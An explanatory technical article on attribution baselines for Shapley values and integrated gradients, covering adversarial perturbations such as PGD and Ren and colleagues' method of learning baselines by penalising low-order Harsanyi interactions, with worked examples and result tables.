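# Recovering clean inputs behind adversarial perturbations with learned baselines

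## Adversarial perturbations, attribution methods and baseline values

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen by an attacker to make the model err. A baseline value is a number that researchers substitute for an input variable to find out how much that variable contributed to the model's output. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University combined these ideas from security and explanation research in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They used optimisation to search for baseline values, and reported that when the search started at an attacked image, it ended closer to the clean original.

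### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function from pixels to classes. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, one intensity per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual design, in which the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a final softmax step converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. People treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's label is the class with the highest one.

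This arrangement does not guarantee that two nearly identical pictures get the same label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change that most increased a network's error, and found perturbations that a person can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the picture. The same perturbation could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. The clean input $x$ is the image before the attacker changed it, and adding the perturbation $\delta$ gives the adversarial example $x_{adv} = x + \delta$.

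Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures how badly the classifier does on the correct label $y$. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack that brightens every pixel with a positive gradient by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative gradient by the same amount. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

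Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of perturbations open to the attacker. The symbol $\Pi$ is a projection, which returns any image that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one. Suppose no pixel may move by more than 0.03 and each step is 0.01. A pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps a positive slope reaches 0.53 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name; it descends the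 negative of the loss.) Ren and colleagues used this attack to make the images that they then tried to recover.

A defender can respond by training the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues did this, and their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strong iterative attack. A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and process the image before classification, which is called purification. Purification succeeds if the classifier gives the right label again. Recovering the clean input is a stricter aim, because the processed image must also resemble $x$.

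### Three ways to measure the difference

"Resemble" needs a measure. For a difference $d$ between two images, with one entry $d_i$ per pixel, the three usual norms are

$$\|d\|_1 = \sum_i |d_i|, \qquad \|d\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change. For a four-pixel image with the difference $d = (0.1, -0.2, 0, 0.2)$, the ℓ1 norm is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04, which is 0.3. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.2.

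The norms can rank two images in opposite orders. The difference $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$ has the value 0.4 in all three norms, so it is smaller than $d$ in ℓ1 and larger than $d$ in ℓ2. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms also grow with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm stays the same. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture moves by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1, the ℓ2 norm is 2.8 and the ℓ1 norm is 78.4. A distance therefore means little unless its norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

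In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights and two classes. They proved that, under mild conditions on the architecture, an adversarial example typically exists at an ℓ2 distance of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ from the input $x$, where $n$ is the number of input values, and that a single gradient step finds one. For an image with 784 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28, so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is about 1/28 of the image's, up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns untrained networks, but it is consistent with attacks on trained ones, where very small perturbations can also change the label.

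### Two attribution methods

Attribution assigns each input variable a number for its contribution to the model's output $f(x)$. For a classifier, this output is usually the score of one class. The baseline $b$ has one value $b_i$ for each variable.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain or cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure. Start with every variable at its baseline value. Shuffle the variables into a random order and switch them to their actual values one at a time. Each switch changes the output by some amount, the marginal benefit of that variable at that point, and the variable's Shapley value is its average marginal benefit over all orders. As a formula, with $N$ the set of all $n$ variables,

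$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the variables in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two variables, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, at the input (5, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). If $x_1$ switches first, the output goes from 0 to 125 and then to 216, so $x_1$ is credited with 125 and $x_2$ with 91. If $x_2$ switches first, it is credited with 1 and $x_1$ with 215. The averages are 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$.

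Integrated gradients does without the shuffling. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move all the variables together along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and accumulate the slope for each variable on the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the cubic example this gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to their sizes. The scores differ from the Shapley values, but both pairs add up to 216. That is no accident. Both methods satisfy

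$$\sum_i (\text{score of variable } i) = f(x) - f(b),$$

so the scores always divide up the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For integrated gradients the name of this property is completeness, and for the Shapley value it is efficiency.

The methods can disagree more sharply than this. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), again with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". In practice, the choice often depends on the amount of computation required. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for most networks, whereas an exact Shapley value needs the output for every subset of variables, a number that doubles with each extra pixel. Researchers working with images therefore estimate the Shapley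 value from a sample of orderings of the variables.

### Why both methods need a baseline

A player can be left out of a game, but a pixel must always have some value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that most models accept only a complete set of input values, so "removing" a variable means deciding what to put in its place. The Shapley value needs such a substitute for every variable outside $S$, and integrated gradients needs a starting point for its line. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this need to how people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the cause had been absent.

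The choice of baseline has a large effect on the scores. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) for the same cubic function and input (5, 1), the second variable equals its baseline value. Both methods then give it a score of 0, and the first variable gets the whole of 216 − 1 = 215.

### What the standard baselines assume

The simplest baseline for images is black, with every pixel at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because image networks give a black image scores near zero, and because a person would also see no objects in it. Using it assumes that darkness carries no information, which is false when the object is dark. Since integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - b_i$, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero against a black baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black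 parts are not highlighted in the attribution map. It also gives a medical example, in which a zero baseline assigns no importance to a blood sugar level of zero, even though that level would be fatal. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

A mean baseline sets each pixel to its average over the data set, assuming that a typical value is uninformative. This is plausible for a single pixel but less so for a patch of average grey in the middle of a photograph. Ren and colleagues object that such patches can form new edges to which the network responds. Tabular data poses a similar problem. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), such data rarely has a neutral reference point, and switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

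Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which assumes that the information is in fine detail. Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains survive a blur. They add that the replacement still depends on the pixels it is supposed to remove, so the removal is incomplete by their definition. The resulting scores also favour sharp edges, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred.

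With sampled baselines, the researcher draws many reference images, from random noise or from the training data, and averages the attributions. This reduces the blind spot, since no one colour is always the reference, but it requires an assumption about the distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show how much the attributions can depend on that assumption. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, let the input be (1, 1), and let the data consist of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers. Whole examples drawn from the data have an average output of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the variables. If the two values are drawn separately, as though the variables were independent, the average output is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide. Another approach is to draw the missing pixels conditionally on the ones that remain. This preserves the correlations in the data but requires a good model of them, which takes a lot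 of computation for images.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested which baseline is best by deleting the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the network's output fell. But deleted pixels also have to be replaced with some value, and the blurred baseline did well especially when the test itself deleted pixels by blurring them. The underlying problem is that there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

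Sundararajan and Najmi treat the baseline as part of the question, so they do not look for a single right one. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know which of the facts they can change affected the decision, and a baseline that keeps the applicant's age fixed answers that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes much the same view and counts dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers do not state which one they used, or present the result as canonical. By contrast, Ren and colleagues hold that a given model has optimal baseline values, and that researchers can find them by looking for the values that make the model's behaviour simplest to describe.

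### Two jobs for a baseline

All of these baselines are meant to represent the absence of information. A low score for the class being explained does not guarantee this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a microscope image with a tiny adversarial perturbation that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. The score is low enough for the image to serve as a baseline when explaining elephant predictions, but traces of the perturbation can appear in the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask that a baseline also convey a complete absence of signal.

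In the experiment on attacked images, the baseline must also represent the clean original. The requirements for this are nearly the opposite of those for attribution. The clean input is full of signal, normally scores high for its true class, and lies within $\varepsilon$ of the attacked image at every pixel after an ℓ∞-limited attack. A black image is therefore useless as an estimate of the clean original, though tolerable as an attribution baseline, and the clean photograph is useless for attribution.

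The choice between the two baselines also changes what the attributions explain. If the input is $x_{adv}$ and the baseline is exactly $x$, the factor $x_i - b_i$ in the integrated gradients formula becomes $\delta_i$. Every pixel that the attacker left alone therefore scores zero, and the scores add up to $f(x_{adv}) - f(x)$. These scores explain the effect of the attack, but not why the network classified the original as a cat.

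Medical imaging has a close parallel. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that a useful baseline for a diseased scan is a healthy version of the same scan. The baseline should contain little evidence for the disease class, look plausible and be close to the input. The clean original behind an adversarial image usually meets the same criteria, with the attacker's wrong class in place of the disease. In that narrower sense it does represent an absence, because it lacks the evidence the attacker added. Geiger and colleagues build their healthy scans with generative models that have learned what such scans look like, whereas Ren and colleagues have no such model and rely on the classifier under attack to guide the search.

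Ren and colleagues expect a learned baseline to recover the clean input because, on their account, adversarial perturbations act through abnormal interactions among pixels, which a good baseline should remove. Whether a learned baseline can recover the clean input has to be tested by experiment, and this is easier to check than whether it correctly represents absence. The experimenter made the attack and still has the clean original $x$, whereas they concede that people usually cannot determine the correct baseline for absence in real images.

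When the clean input $x$ is known, we can check both the distance from the candidate image to $x$ and label recovery, meaning that the classifier again gives the class it gave to $x$. An image can pass one check and fail the other, since it can move towards $x$ but stay on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, or regain the right label while moving further from $x$. Whether the image has moved closer can also depend on the norm. In the four-pixel example, going from a difference of $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$ to one of $(0.1, -0.2, 0, 0.2)$ reduces the ℓ2 distance but increases the ℓ1 distance. The size of the improvement matters too, because shrinking every entry of $\delta$ by 1% would bring the image closer in all three norms and leave the attack almost untouched. It also matters how close a simpler method, such as a light blur, would have come from the same starting point.

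## Theory: how a baseline is learned from a model's interactions

To let an optimiser search for a baseline, Ren and colleagues score each candidate using interactions, the parts of a model's output that are due to several input variables acting together. They argue that a wrong baseline value makes one interaction look like many, so the right baseline is the one that produces the fewest interactions.

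### Masked inputs and the Harsanyi dividend

For an input $x$ with $n$ variables and a set $S$ of variables to keep, the masked input $x_S$ is $x$ with all the other variables set to their baseline values. There are $2^n$ masked inputs, from the input itself, $x_N$, to the baseline, $x_\emptyset$. The model's output on a masked input, $v(x_S)$, is $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula.

The interaction of the set $S$ is its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from cooperative game theory that bears the name of the economist John Harsanyi:

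$$I_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(x_L).$$

The sum runs over all subsets $L$ of $S$, with signs that alternate according to how many variables are missing. For two variables $p$ and $q$ it comes to

$$I_{\{p,q\}} = v(x_{\{p,q\}}) - v(x_{\{p\}}) - v(x_{\{q\}}) + v(x_\emptyset),$$

which is what the two variables add together minus what each adds alone. For a larger set, the formula takes the change in output when the whole set switches from baseline to actual values, and subtracts the interactions of all the smaller sets inside it. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its set.

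Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a bird's head. Suppose a network's score for "bird" rises when a forehead, eyes and a beak appear together. These three parts then have an interaction of order three. Masking the forehead removes that interaction, but any separate interaction between the eyes and the beak survives because the forehead is not part of it. Ren and colleagues call such interactions "causal patterns". The term refers to the effect of the inputs' presence on the model's score, not to causation in real birds.

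Interactions add up to the output. For every set $S$,

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} I_L.$$

Replacing each $I_L$ with its definition proves this. The output on any smaller masked input then appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only $v(x_S)$ is left. Ren and colleagues call the result faithfulness because the interactions reproduce the model's output on all $2^n$ masked inputs. But the cancellation works for any function and any baseline, so the theorem cannot be used to choose between baselines.

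A second theorem, which goes back to Harsanyi, connects interactions to attribution:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I_T}{|T|}.$$

The sum runs over every set $T$ that contains $i$, so the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the variables in it. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1) with a zero baseline, the first variable alone adds 125, the second alone adds 1, and their interaction adds 216 − 125 − 1 = 90. Each variable gets half of the interaction, so the Shapley values are 125 + 45 = 170 and 1 + 45 = 46, which match the average over orderings.

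### What a wrong baseline value does

Ren and colleagues say a bad baseline can distort the interactions in two ways. If the baseline for the bird's forehead is a blurred forehead, masking the forehead removes only part of the head's contribution, and the formula assigns the rest to the eyes and the beak. If the baseline is black, masking all three parts may leave a black line in the picture, and the network may respond to it. The theorems concern the first kind of distortion, where masking leaves part of a contribution behind.

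They apply to functions of the form

$$f(x) = w\prod_{j \in S}(x_j - \delta_j).$$

Setting any one variable to its $\delta_j$ makes the product zero, so $\delta_j$ is the natural value to represent that variable's absence. With these values as the baseline, the function has a single interaction, which contains every variable in $S$. If $m'$ of the baseline values are wrong, the function can have up to $2^{m'}$ interactions.

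The paper's worked example uses the two-variable function $f = w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ with input (3, 4), so each factor equals 1 and the output is $w$. The table gives every step, first with the correct baseline (2, 3) and then with (1, 1).

| Quantity | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both variables at baseline | 0 | $(-1)(-2)w = 2w$ |
| Output with only $x_p$ at its actual value | 0 | $(1)(-2)w = -2w$ |
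| Output with only $x_q$ at its actual value | 0 | $(-1)(1)w = -w$ |
| Output with both at their actual values | $w$ | $w$ |
| $I_\emptyset$ | 0 | $2w$ |
| $I_{\{p\}}$ | 0 | $-2w - 2w = -4w$ |
| $I_{\{q\}}$ | 0 | $-w - 2w = -3w$ |
| $I_{\{p,q\}}$ | $w$ | $w + 2w + w + 2w = 6w$ |
| Shapley value of $x_p$ | $w/2$ | $-4w + 3w = -w$ |
| Shapley value of $x_q$ | $w/2$ | $-3w + 3w = 0$ |

With the wrong baseline, (1, 1), there are four terms instead of one, and the largest is six times the output. The Shapley values change from an even split to a negative score for one variable and zero for the other. Ren and colleagues call the second pair incorrect, which is right if (2, 3) represents absence for this function. As a comparison between the input and (1, 1), however, the scores are accurate because they add up to $-w$, and the output falls from $2w$ at (1, 1) to $w$ at the input.

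Some algebra that does not come from the paper shows where the extra terms originate. Each factor splits into two parts,

$$x_j - \delta_j = (x_j - b_j) + (b_j - \delta_j).$$

Here this gives $2 - 1$ for the first variable and $3 - 2$ for the second. Multiplying out $(2-1)(3-2)$ gives 6 − 4 − 3 + 2, and these four terms are the four effects in the table. If a baseline value is correct, $b_j - \delta_j$ is zero and half of the terms vanish. So each wrong baseline value doubles the number of interactions, unless the variable is already at its baseline value.

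Ren and colleagues also count the interactions of each order. With $m'$ wrong baseline values, there are $\binom{m'}{k-|S|+m'}$ interactions of order $k$. For a product of five variables with two wrong values, this gives one interaction of order three, two of order four and one of order five. The extra interactions always involve fewer variables than the original.

One function Ren and colleagues used to illustrate this is $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ with every variable at 1. The correct baseline is zero. If every baseline value is 0.5 instead, each factor splits into 0.5 + 0.5, and all 32 subsets, including the empty one, have an effect of 1/32. The order-five interaction, which accounts for the entire output under the correct baseline, then accounts for about 3% of it.

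These theorems assume products in which each variable has one value that makes the whole product zero. Such values are not guaranteed to exist for a trained network, and Ren and colleagues rely on experiments to argue that the same reasoning applies.

### From counting interactions to a loss

The ideal objective is to find the baseline $b$ with the fewest salient interactions, meaning those whose absolute value exceeds some threshold. Counting them directly requires computing an interaction for every set of input variables. A computer can list all 4,096 sets for a small census table with twelve variables, but a 28-by-28 image has $2^{784}$ sets, a number with 237 digits. Ren and colleagues describe learning a baseline by listing every interaction as NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

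Their way round this relies on the leftovers being smaller than the interaction they came from. If wrong baselines turn high-order interactions into low-order ones, penalising low-order interactions should push the baseline towards the correct values. And low-order interactions can be penalised without listing them, because the marginal benefit of a variable $i$ in a context $S$ already contains them:

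$$\Delta v_i(S) = v(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - v(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} I_{L\cup\{i\}}.$$

The context is the set of other variables that have their actual values. If it has $m$ variables, the sum includes only interactions of order $m+1$ or less. Ren and colleagues call $m$ the order of the marginal benefit. Averaging the marginal benefit over all contexts of size $m$ gives the $m$-order Shapley value $\phi_i^{(m)}$, and averaging that over $m$ from 0 to $n-1$ gives the ordinary Shapley value.

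The 2021 version of the paper turns this into two loss functions:

$$L_{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{x\in X}\,\sum_{m}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v_i(S)\Big|,$$

$$L_{\text{marginal}} = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{x\in X}\,\sum_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Big|\Delta v_i(S)\Big|.$$

Here $i$ runs over all the variables, $X$ is a set of inputs, and the context sizes $m$ come from a uniform draw between 0 and $\lambda$, the largest size to penalise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over contexts, so the quantity between the bars in $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ is $\phi_i^{(m)}$. The optimiser changes only the baseline values and keeps the network's parameters fixed.

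$L_{\text{Shapley}}$ takes the absolute value after averaging a pixel's effects over contexts, while $L_{\text{marginal}}$ takes it before. Suppose that switching on a pixel raises the output by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The effects average to zero, so the pixel adds nothing to $L_{\text{Shapley}}$, but they count in full toward $L_{\text{marginal}}$. Ren and colleagues describe $L_{\text{marginal}}$ as more fine-grained and use it for the attacked images.

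It is worth finding out where these losses are lowest, and simple functions make that possible. (The calculations in the next three paragraphs do not come from the paper.) For the two-variable example with only the empty context, both losses equal

$$|w|\,\Big(|3-b_p|\,|b_q-3| + |b_p-2|\,|4-b_q|\Big).$$

At the wrong baseline (1, 1) this is $7|w|$, and at the correct baseline (2, 3) it is zero. It is also zero at (3, 4), the input itself. Whenever the baseline equals the input, switching a variable to its actual value changes nothing, so every marginal benefit is zero. Such a baseline leaves no interactions of any order and is useless for attribution because every score is zero.

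Using several inputs removes the problem. For a second input of (5, 7), the loss is zero at (2, 3) and (5, 7), so only (2, 3) gives a total of zero across both inputs. The sum over $X$ in the formulas is therefore essential. Ren and colleagues state that their method can learn either one baseline for all inputs or a different one for each. If each input has its own baseline and is alone in the sum, the loss by itself cannot rule out the trivial answer. In the experiment on attacked images, the search starts a short distance from the clean input, so the choice of images in the sum matters a great deal.

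A linear model has no interactions between variables to simplify. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the marginal benefit of variable $i$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ in every context. Both losses then reduce to the total distance between each baseline value and the data, which the median minimises, so the learned baseline is the median of each variable. More generally, the penalty falls on genuine low-order effects as well as on leftovers, and it pulls the baseline towards typical values whenever the genuine effects dominate.

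Ren and colleagues also argue that weakening low-order interactions should strengthen high-order ones, because the weighted interactions add up to $v(x_N) - v(x_\emptyset)$, which they treat as relatively stable. But $v(x_\emptyset)$ is the output at the baseline, which changes during the search, and the total falls to zero if the baseline reaches the input. In their tests, the losses behaved as intended. On a small network for census data, the learned baseline reduced low-order interactions compared with a zero baseline, and it also reduced the number of salient ones.

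### Running the search

Even the low orders involve too many contexts to evaluate them all, so Ren and colleagues sample. In each epoch, or pass through the data, they choose input variables at random (100 pixels for images) and draw 100 random contexts for each variable and context size. They start the search with every baseline value at zero or at the data set's mean.

They set $\lambda = 0.2n$ for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and $\lambda = 0.5n$ for tables of census and credit data. For MNIST, this allows contexts of up to 156 pixels, which is a broad definition of "low order". A pen stroke or the corner of a 7 may cover far fewer pixels, so the penalty includes many interactions that a person would call real features of the digit.

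The output $v$ also varies. For $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ it is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that class. For $L_{\text{marginal}}$ on MNIST, Ren and colleagues replaced the change in this score with the change in the network's second-last layer, whose values are called features:

$$|\Delta v_i(S)| = \big\|h(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - h(x_S)\big\|_1.$$

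Here $h$ is the list of features. Using the features is meant to speed up learning, since the optimiser receives a gradient from every feature instead of from one number. The decomposition into interactions still applies to each feature separately. However, the penalty no longer involves the correct class, and it includes changes in features that hardly affect the label.

For attributions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, each image was divided into 64 square blocks with a single baseline colour per block. This simplified the problem further by reducing the number of values to learn from 3,072 to 192.

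The search still takes hours. On one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, learning with $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ took 1 hour 3 minutes for a network with 12 input variables, 2 hours 32 minutes for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST, and 3 hours 44 minutes for the deeper ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Estimating the Shapley values takes additional time. Ren and colleagues list the heavy computation as the shortcoming of their method. They used 1,000 samples to estimate the Shapley values, because beyond that number repeated estimates usually differed by less than a tenth of their size.

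The ratio $R$ checks whether the search achieved its purpose by comparing the interactions in masked images with those in the originals. It measures how much of the original interactions remains after masking, plus any new ones the mask creates, so a lower value is better.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |
| Mean | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blur | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
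| Sampled conditionally on the visible pixels | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Learned | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |

The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both data sets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, the zero baseline has a ratio above 1 on MNIST, even though it is black, like the background of the digits. The comparison favours the learned baseline because $R$ is computed from the same kind of quantity that the optimiser was reducing. The result shows that the optimisation works, but does not establish whether fewer interactions mean a better representation of absence.

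### Simplicity as a definition of absence

A sceptic can object that the method assumes what it needs to prove. Nobody observes the absence of a pixel, so Ren and colleagues define it as whatever pixel value makes the list of interactions shortest, and then search for that value. Someone who defines absence differently has no reason to accept the result, however well the optimiser performs.

Ren and colleagues reply by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two adequate descriptions. Their example is the function $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4-1)$, which has two interactions if the baseline for $x_4$ is 1. The same function can be written as $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3x_4 - 1.5x_3$, which has three interactions and suits a baseline of 0. Both forms are exact, and they choose the shorter. This is a reasonable convention for describing a function, but using it to find what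 a model treats as missing information requires a further assumption, that the model's shortest description is also the one that shows this.

They offer some evidence for that premise. They compared the interactions in an ordinary image with those in white noise, which they assumed carries less information for classification. The average strength was 5.5285 for the image and 0.2321 for the noise, about 24 times weaker. So an uninformative input can have weak interactions. But weak interactions don't imply that an input is uninformative, because with the trivial baseline, where an image is measured against itself, even an informative image has no interactions.

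Nor does simplicity always give a single answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this with a function that, with its variables renumbered, is

$$y = (x_1-0.5)(x_2-3)(x_3+2) + (x_1+0.5)(x_4-3)(x_5+2) + x_6.$$

The first product vanishes if $x_1$ is 0.5 and the second if it is −0.5, so $x_1$ has two equally good baseline values. They regard this as a matter of perspective, and report that searches from different starting points on the credit data agreed except in a few variables with several local minima. The choice can still affect the scores considerably. Suppose $x_1 = 1.5$ and the other four factors each equal 1. With the baseline 0.5, $x_1$ belongs to two interactions of size 1 and has a Shapley value of 2/3. With −0.5, the two interactions have size 2 and the Shapley value is 4/3. (This arithmetic is also not from the paper.) Both baselines give the same number of interactions, so Occam's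 razor provides no reason to prefer either score.

The main rival definition of an absent pixel is based on realism. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021) objects that combining an input's pixels with a fixed baseline produces images unlike any real data. It argues that explanations computed off the data manifold, the region that realistic inputs occupy, are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features. It instead draws the missing variables conditionally on the visible ones. Under this definition, a pixel is absent when its value is unknown, regardless of how many interactions remain.

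Ren and colleagues reply that a baseline that looks unrealistic to people need not produce abnormal features inside a network, because different networks process images differently. This is a fair but limited point. Taufiq et al. (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, find problems with both unrealistic and realistic inputs. Explanations that use inputs off the data manifold are sensitive to how the model behaves on inputs that may never occur in practice, while on-manifold explanations depend so heavily on the data distribution that they can be misleading about the model. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only within the region of realistic data, a restriction that a learned baseline does not have.

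### Later work on interactions

Looking for the baseline with the fewest important interactions makes sense only if some baseline gives a trained network far fewer than thousands. Ren and colleagues report that fewer than 100 salient interactions are usually enough to approximate a network's output on all masked versions of an input. Much of the later research is about how general this sparsity is, and a good deal of it comes from the same group. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) refers to more than 30 papers on the theory in three years.

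Experiments mostly support sparsity. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports only a few salient interactions in the networks it examined, with most of the others close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) extends the check to language models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It divides the strength of each interaction by that of the strongest one for the same model and data set, then sorts the interactions by strength. The resulting curves also support sparsity, but the paper still calls it an assumption of its analysis, as it is in learning baselines.

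A proof exists, under conditions. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) set out to show that sparse interactions usually emerge in a well-trained network. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates the three conditions, which are together sufficient:

- The network has no interactions above some order $M$.
- Its average confidence rises as more variables have their actual values.
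- Its confidence stays relatively stable when some of the variables are masked.

All three conditions concern masked inputs, so they depend on the baseline. A network might satisfy them with a mean baseline but violate them with a black one that adds new lines to the image. The theorem therefore describes what to expect once a suitable baseline has been chosen, and is not independent evidence that the sparsest baseline represents absence.

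The first condition is also in slight tension with the losses. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* treats extremely high-order interactions as over-fitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn, while Ren and colleagues penalise low orders to strengthen high ones. The two are compatible if the network's real interactions are larger than the leftovers but much smaller than the whole image, in which case much depends on $\lambda$. The tension matters more for attacked images, because Ren and colleagues attribute the effect of an attack to abnormal high-order interactions, and their losses do not penalise high orders directly.

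There is also more than one way to divide an output into interactions. The Harsanyi dividend describes AND relationships, in which every variable must be present. Later papers add OR relationships, in which any one variable is enough. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) compares its own method of extracting interactions with the original Harsanyi version, and finds that its interactions are sparser and more consistent across networks. This supports the theory in general but weakens the argument from Occam's razor. If another way of dividing the output describes it more briefly, the baseline with the fewest AND interactions may not give the shortest description overall.

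The choice of what counts as one variable raises a similar difficulty. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, by Zheng, Deng and Zhang, starts from the fact that a group's attribution can differ from the sum of its members' attributions. For example, if three pixels have a single interaction of size 1 and it is divided equally, each gets 1/3, so two of them together get 2/3. If those two are treated as one block, there are only two variables, so the block gets 1/2. The paper analyses such conflicts with AND and OR interactions and extends the Shapley value to groups. The conflict matters in practice for learned baselines because on CIFAR-10 each block of 16 pixels counted as one variable.

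Researchers have tested a related idea of sparsity outside image classification. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only a few variables as input. Its algorithm for provable explanations is efficient when the interacting variables form small groups. To check whether such groups also arise from data, the researchers trained an ordinary network on medical records, detected its most important interactions and built an additive model from those alone. On both data sets, for diabetes and heart disease, the additive model's accuracy was competitive with the original network's, and the algorithm solved every case. A few interactions were enough for prediction on these small tables, which supports sparsity as a working assumption for such data. The result doesn't show which value a variable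 should take when it is absent.

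## Controlled tests on functions whose correct baseline is known

The correct baseline for a photograph isn't known, so Ren and colleagues also tested their method on formulas simple enough for a person to work out the answer. In some tests they checked the learned baseline values directly, and in others they checked the Shapley values computed with a baseline.

### Finding the baseline of a formula

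They generated 100 random functions from addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every input variable is either 0 or 1. A typical function is

$$y = s - x_4x_5 + \tfrac{1}{4}(x_6+x_7)^2,$$

where $s$ stands for the sigmoid of $3(x_1x_2 - x_3) - 1.5$.

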